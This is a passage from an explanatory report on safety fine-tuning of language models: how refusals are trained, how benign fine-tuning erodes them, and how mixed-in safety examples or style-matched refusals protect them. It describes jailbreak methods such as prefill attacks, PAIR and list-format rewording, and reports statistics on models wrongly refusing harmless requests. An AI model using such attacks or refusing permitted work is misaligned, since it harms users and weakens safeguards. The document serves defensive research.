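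OPSA was especially good at resisting attacks that write the start of the model's reply. These attacks never succeeded against the trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, in which another model keeps revising its request until the attack succeeds.

For unsafe requests, OPSA instructs the teacher not to offer a safer or educational version of the answer, so the student learns plain refusals. OpenAI trains its models to offer such versions, which it calls safe-completions. A developer using OPSA's method could also ask the teacher for safe-completions, but measuring the flip rate would then require a judge that can grade partial answers.

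### Plain fine-tuning, reasoning and preference optimisation

The training method can also affect general ability. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared plain SFT, SFT with written reasoning, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that needs no reference model. They trained three models on Alpaca and BeaverTails data, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They measured general ability with 200 MMLU questions. Ranges show repeated measurements of the same trained model.

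| Model and method | Harmful replies on WildJailbreak | XSTest safe prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, plain SFT | 44.2% | 36.0% | 52.5–55.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | 41.0–43.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | 45.0–48.0 |
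| Qwen3-8B, plain SFT | 35.3% | 62.4% | 55.5–59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | 49.5–57.0 |

ORPO produced the safest models on this test, and both alternatives to plain SFT caused fewer false refusals. Their effect on ability is less clear. Training on reasoning gave the best MMLU score for Qwen, which is already a reasoning model, and the worst for Gemma, which isn't. This may be because models do best with examples in a format they already use, but three models are too few to establish that.

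These scores can't show how much capability the models lost through safety training, because Nguyen and colleagues don't report MMLU results from before training. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, and one model's score changed by 7.5 points between measurements. The ORPO models also trained on a different mix of data, apparently without the Alpaca examples, which may be why they did worse than plain SFT. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so it would miss much of the damage to reasoning that Huang and colleagues found.

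### What each source of responses costs

Most of the cost of borrowed data comes from writing and checking the responses rather than from training on them. Huang and colleagues trained a 32B model on DirectRefusal in 10 minutes on eight large graphics processors, and the longer SafeChain examples took 15 minutes. Creating SafeChain required 250,000 replies from a 70B model, and Wang and colleagues wrote and graded about 41 responses for every one they kept. Both datasets are public, so other developers can use them for free.

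| Source | Main expense | Quality control | What the model must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Writers' and reviewers' time | Reviewers can read every response | Least, because the responses can teach new rules |
| A stronger model | Generating and grading many responses | A judge model can select the best; people can check a sample | Little, though an unfamiliar style may damage reasoning |
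| Borrowed responses, rewritten by the model | One rewrite per response | Automatic checks catch only obvious failures | How to paraphrase without changing the decision |
| The model itself, under an instruction | One response per request | A safety filter, which won't notice weak reasoning | What is harmful, and how to refuse |
| The model's attempts, corrected during training | New replies throughout training | No fixed dataset to review; the instruction has to be right | The same, and the instruction must change its behaviour |

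Training on fresh attempts is by far the slowest method. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues' version took 37.2 hours, compared with 3.05 hours for ThinkSafe, including the time to write the data. They got most of the benefit in 3.45 hours by adding a penalty to ThinkSafe that keeps the model close to its original predictions on harmless requests. The resulting model was safer than the one trained on fresh attempts and only 0.2 points behind it on reasoning.

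Self-generated responses are also limited by the model's existing safety training and knowledge. Lee and colleagues warn that their method may fail on base models with no earlier safety training. R1-Distill-1.5B is a partial example. Even the best instruction flipped only 54% of its replies, and after OPSA it still gave harmful replies to about a third of unsafe requests. A model also won't write a good refusal about a dangerous chemical if it has no information about the danger, and a general instruction to refuse doesn't include a company's own rules. For those subjects, a developer still needs responses from experts or a better-informed model, which the model being trained could then rewrite in its own words.

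The safety filter can also fail to recognize some kinds of harmful reply. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard both to select ThinkSafe's training data and to grade the results, so the test would miss any kind that the filter had let through. People should check a sample of the final model's answers, even when no person wrote any of the training data.

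## Keeping refusals when the model is fine-tuned again

A model's refusals can weaken after its developer releases it. For example, a company might download a chat model that refuses unsafe requests and fine-tune it on harmless data of its own, such as legal summaries. The resulting model may help with some unsafe requests that the original refused, even though the new training data contains none.

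In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, and it replied "I can't fulfill that request." After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began its answer with "1. Plan the heist". After the same amount of training on GSM8K's school mathematics problems instead, it still refused.

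### Which harmless data weakens refusals

In a November 2026 study, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on five datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests) are instruction-style datasets, in which users ask for many different things. GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions) are task-style datasets, with one kind of question and one kind of answer. The team used LoRA and 1,600 examples for every run, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

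They then gave each model 288 unsafe requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Partial help counted as harmful compliance even with a disclaimer, but a lecture or a safe alternative did not. The table shows the rate of harmful compliance in percent, with the lowest and highest values across the three seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
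| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34–59 | 34–58 | 36–43 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 25–26 | 25–32 | 23–34 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 64–68 | 46–52 | 77–92 | 22–25 | 23–28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18–24 | 10–18 | 14–15 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19–29 | 29–48 | 7–12 | 24–36 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 16–24 | 11–19 | 10–36 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13–22 | 16–22 | 14–17 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |
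| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 17–22 | 11–17 | 18–21 | 1.0–2.1 | 0.3–2.8 |

Cao and colleagues count refusals as weakened when harmful compliance rises by at least 10 points. In the first seven models, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, on Dolly in 18 and on Code-Alpaca in 15. The task-style data weakened refusals only when OLMo was trained on GSM8K.

The study doesn't explain why instruction-style data does more damage. One likely reason is that AdvBench's unsafe requests are commands, such as to write a script or a guide, and many of Alpaca's requests are too. Math word problems are much less similar to AdvBench's requests. If refusals spread between similar requests, as Lu and colleagues found, then compliance probably does too.

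Task-style data can weaken refusals, though. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 81.0%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% after the same training, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' runs. Both groups used LoRA, so the difference probably comes from other training settings or from the tests.

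The amount of change to the weights also affects how well refusals survive. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on the three instruction-style datasets, harmful compliance reached 54% to 84%, compared with 34% to 59% with LoRA. Reasoning models can also lose the habit of reasoning before they answer, as a DeepSeek-R1 model almost entirely did after instruction-style training.

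### Variation between seeds

A random seed determines details such as the order of the training examples. When the same model was trained on the same dataset with three seeds, the gap between the highest and lowest harmful compliance rates had a median of 5 percentage points and a maximum of 26. The largest gap came from Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca, whose three runs complied with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% of harmful requests. Each trained model answered the same 288 requests, always using the most likely next token, so the gap reflects real differences in how the models respond to those requests.

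A developer who ran only the first of these would see a rise of about 9 points and might accept it, while another using the same data and settings could release a model that helps with more than a third of the requests. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, whether the rise passed 10 points depended on the seed.

This also makes small differences between protective methods hard to trust. If two methods are each run once, and one gives 12% harmful compliance and the other 16%, new seeds could easily reverse the order.

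### The model can still tell harmful requests apart

A fine-tuned model might refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but no longer acts on the difference. To find out which had happened, Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal states of each original chat model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

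They used two positions in the input. One is the last token of the user's request. The other is the last token of the chat template, the markers that tell the model to start its reply. At that second position the model computes the first token of its answer. For each position, they measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{after}}}{d'_{\text{before}}}$$

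Here $\mu$ is an average score and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores within a group. A retention of 1 means fine-tuning left the separation unchanged.

| Position | Retention where refusals weakened | Retention where they held |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Just before the reply | 0.38 | 0.87 |

These figures are medians, but the result at the end of the request held in all 138 fine-tuned models, including a Ministral model that complied with 92% of unsafe requests. Just before the reply, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request scores 0 and its average harmful request scores 1, the bank robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but only to 1.01 after GSM8K. The requests that a model went on to help with had moved furthest.

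Fine-tuning seems to weaken the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, and the change starts early. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention just before the reply had already fallen to 0.50 after 200 training examples, so a short training run is not necessarily safe.

However, a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Their harmful and harmless requests also came from different datasets, which made the two groups easier to separate. At the usual threshold, the original models' probes at the end of the request caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources. A company using such a probe as a safety monitor would therefore need to recalibrate it on requests like those its users send.

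The result is encouraging for prevention, because a few examples may be enough to keep the model refusing unsafe requests if it still recognises them.

### Which safety examples to mix back in

The usual remedy is to add safety examples to the new training data. Developers typically want to add as few as possible, because the new data is meant to teach something else. The section on how many refusals to add covers the amount for first-time safety tuning.

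Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether some examples protect a model better than others. They started from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data and used a classifier to sort it into four types:

| Request | Response | Example from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Declines to outline how to steal from Starbucks |
| Harmful | Safe explanation | Discusses religious customs that some people consider intolerable |
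| Harmless | Refusal | Answers a request to research Kentucky's robbery laws with "No, robbery is illegal" |
| Harmless | Help | Offers to demonstrate how to cook something |

They added 50 examples to general training data, testing each of four types separately. Refusals of harmful requests lowered harm scores the most, while helpfulness scores stayed about the same for all four types. The harm scores came from Bianchi and colleagues' scoring model, which may favour refusals.

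Next, the researchers varied the topics of the safety examples. A language model labelled each example with categories of harm, and the researchers drew equal numbers from every category. Their best overall method, which they call behaviour-aware sampling, does this using only refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. The harm scores run from 0 to 4, and attack success is the share of disguised harmful prompts from the SALAD-Bench test set that got an unsafe reply.

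| Safety examples | Harm: random choice | Harm: equal categories | Harm: equal categories, refusals only | Attack success: random choice | Attack success: equal categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
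| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Without safety examples, the harm score was 2.37. Careful selection clearly helped at 100 and 150 examples, but the number of examples mattered more. By interpolation, 150 well-chosen examples were about as effective as 205 random ones. With 500 or more, selection made little difference.

The conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, claims a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more data. The 41% matches a run with 100 extra examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. Choosing 100 examples at random reduced harm by about 22%, so roughly half of the claimed reduction came from adding safety examples, regardless of how they were chosen.

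The main experiments also appear to start from the base version of Llama 2, which had no finished safety training to lose. Smaller tests on two finished assistants are closer to what a company does when it adapts a released model. With 100 examples, behaviour-aware sampling lowered the harm score from 0.83 to 0.70 for Llama 3 Instruct and from 1.09 to 0.97 for Qwen2.5 Instruct. Pham and colleagues don't report these assistants' scores without safety examples, so it isn't clear how much harm the examples prevented in total.

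False refusals on XSTest rose with the number of safety examples, but the team shows this only in a graph. Leaving out refusals of harmless requests, like the one about Kentucky's laws, should reduce the problem. The team measured helpfulness with a reward model and did not test mathematics, coding or any other specific task.

Refusals for this purpose are cheap to make. In a second experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote about 3,000 refusals to harmful BeaverTails requests for roughly $0.70. At every size tested, these refusals led to fewer successful attacks than safe examples chosen at random from BeaverTails.

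### Matching the style of the new data

With *SafeStyle*, the developer rewrites the safety examples to resemble the new task. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed the method in *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025, later revised) after finding that a request's format affects whether a model refuses it. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct refused "chemical warfare agents" but complied with "create a list of chemical warfare agents". Of 36 chat models, 32 complied more often with unsafe requests in their original wording than with versions stripped of phrases like "create a list of". The comparison is a little unfair, since a bare phrase isn't an instruction.

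Their fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. They rewrote 1,000 harmless Alpaca requests as requests for lists or poems and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set. Harmful compliance rose most sharply when the unsafe test requests asked for the same format as the training data. A paraphrase of the list request still had this effect, so the model wasn't just reacting to a fixed phrase. Training on a variety of styles increased harmful compliance the least.

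*SafeStyle* takes 50 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, rewrites the requests to match the style of the new data, and mixes the rewritten examples with 10,000 harmless ones. If a company is training a model to draft legal documents, for example, a request about counterfeiting becomes a request for a legal document about counterfeiting, still paired with a refusal. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points, on requests in the same style as the training data.

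| Style of the new data | Harmful compliance: no safety examples | Harmful compliance: 50 ordinary ones | Harmful compliance: 50 matched ones | Win rate: no safety examples | Win rate: 50 matched ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | +8.6 | +7.0 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +16.8 | +16.6 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 | +7.5 | +7.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 | +19.7 | +16.4 |
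| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

Matching made a large difference for poems and legal documents and almost none for lists. It helped Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct even more on legal documents, where harmful compliance rose by 44.5 points with ordinary safety examples and fell by 6.4 points with matched ones.

Matched safety examples reduced task performance only slightly. Across three models and six styles, the win rate was on average about half a point lower than with no safety examples. The largest drop was 5.6 points, for Qwen on Shakespearean English. These win rates measure how well a model answers in a given style, so they don't measure whether it drafts a sound contract.

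Matching mattered less with real datasets, which already contain many styles. Ordinary and matched safety examples gave results within one point of each other in all three models after training on Dolly, and matched examples did better by one to six points after training on Alpaca. Developers with varied training data can therefore probably use ordinary safety examples, but those who train on a single format have good reason to match it.

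Xiao and colleagues did not measure false refusals. They used XSTest, but only its unsafe prompts. This is a serious gap because *SafeStyle* often made models comply with fewer unsafe requests than before fine-tuning. A 34-point drop in compliance for Shakespearean English could mean that the model has better judgement or that it refuses more requests of every kind.

Fifty examples were enough in Xiao and colleagues' experiments but had little effect in Pham and colleagues' main experiments, probably largely because the starting models differed. Xiao and colleagues used finished assistants, which already tended to refuse. In Pham and colleagues' tests, after 100 random safety examples were added, the base version of Llama 3 had a harm score of 1.80 and the finished assistant had a score of 0.83.

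Both teams used Bianchi and colleagues' safety data. Neither tried replacing its refusals with rationales alone, a change that reduced false refusals in Kim and Kim's work.

### Protecting refusals without extra examples

A developer can also change how the model trains on the new data. Xiao and colleagues tested a method from Qi and colleagues that limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a reply. In Llama, the method kept harmful compliance within one point of the original model's rate for five styles and lowered it by 6.5 points for the sixth. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the damage appears just before the reply begins. But the model also learned less of the new style. For legal documents, its win rate rose by 14.2 points, compared with 19.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning.

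Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt after training was less reliable. Llama's harmful compliance on legal documents still rose by 31 points.

Heimann and Jacob changed the weights on different parts of each training response instead. In GSM8K, a long worked solution precedes a short final answer, which makes up only 5% of the response tokens. They gave the solution and the answer equal total weight in the loss, and also tried putting even more weight on the answer. They measured both kinds of error, averaged over five seeds:

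| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95.5% | 19.8% | 58.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 7.3% | 68.4 |
| Equal weight | 85.7% | 10.2% | 67.4 |
| More weight on the answer | 89.2% | 11.3% | 64.8 |

Equal weighting recovered about a third of the lost refusals, with almost no loss in mathematics performance. False refusals rose by three points but stayed well below the original rate. The method suits only datasets where each long response contains a short, clearly marked answer. In Alpaca, most of the response is the answer, so equal weighting would emphasise the wrong part.

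Ordinary fine-tuning cut the odds of refusing a harmful request to about a fifth and the odds of refusing a harmless one to about a third. Much of what the model lost was therefore a general tendency to refuse, including some unwanted refusals of harmless requests.

### A checking routine

Since neither the type of data nor one training run reliably predicts the damage, anyone who fine-tunes a released model should test for it:

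1. Test the original model with the system prompt and settings that the product will use. Measure harmful compliance, false refusals and performance on the new task.
2. Write some test prompts in the style of the task. For a legal drafting tool, an unsafe one might ask for a letter that tricks tenants out of their deposits, and a harmless one for a letter that warns tenants about such tricks.
3. Fine-tune with at least three seeds and repeat all the tests. Look at the worst seed as well as the average.
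4. If harmful compliance has risen, add about 50 varied refusals per 10,000 training examples, in the style of the task if it has one, and some harmless look-alikes with full answers. Train again with the same seeds, and add more refusals only if the tests show a need.
5. Choose one trained model on the basis of both errors and the task score. Test that exact model on new prompts before release, because the best of several seeds may owe part of its score to luck.

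About 300 unsafe prompts are enough to detect large changes. At a harmful compliance rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. A developer who uses the same prompts before and after training can also find every prompt where the model's behaviour changed and read those replies.
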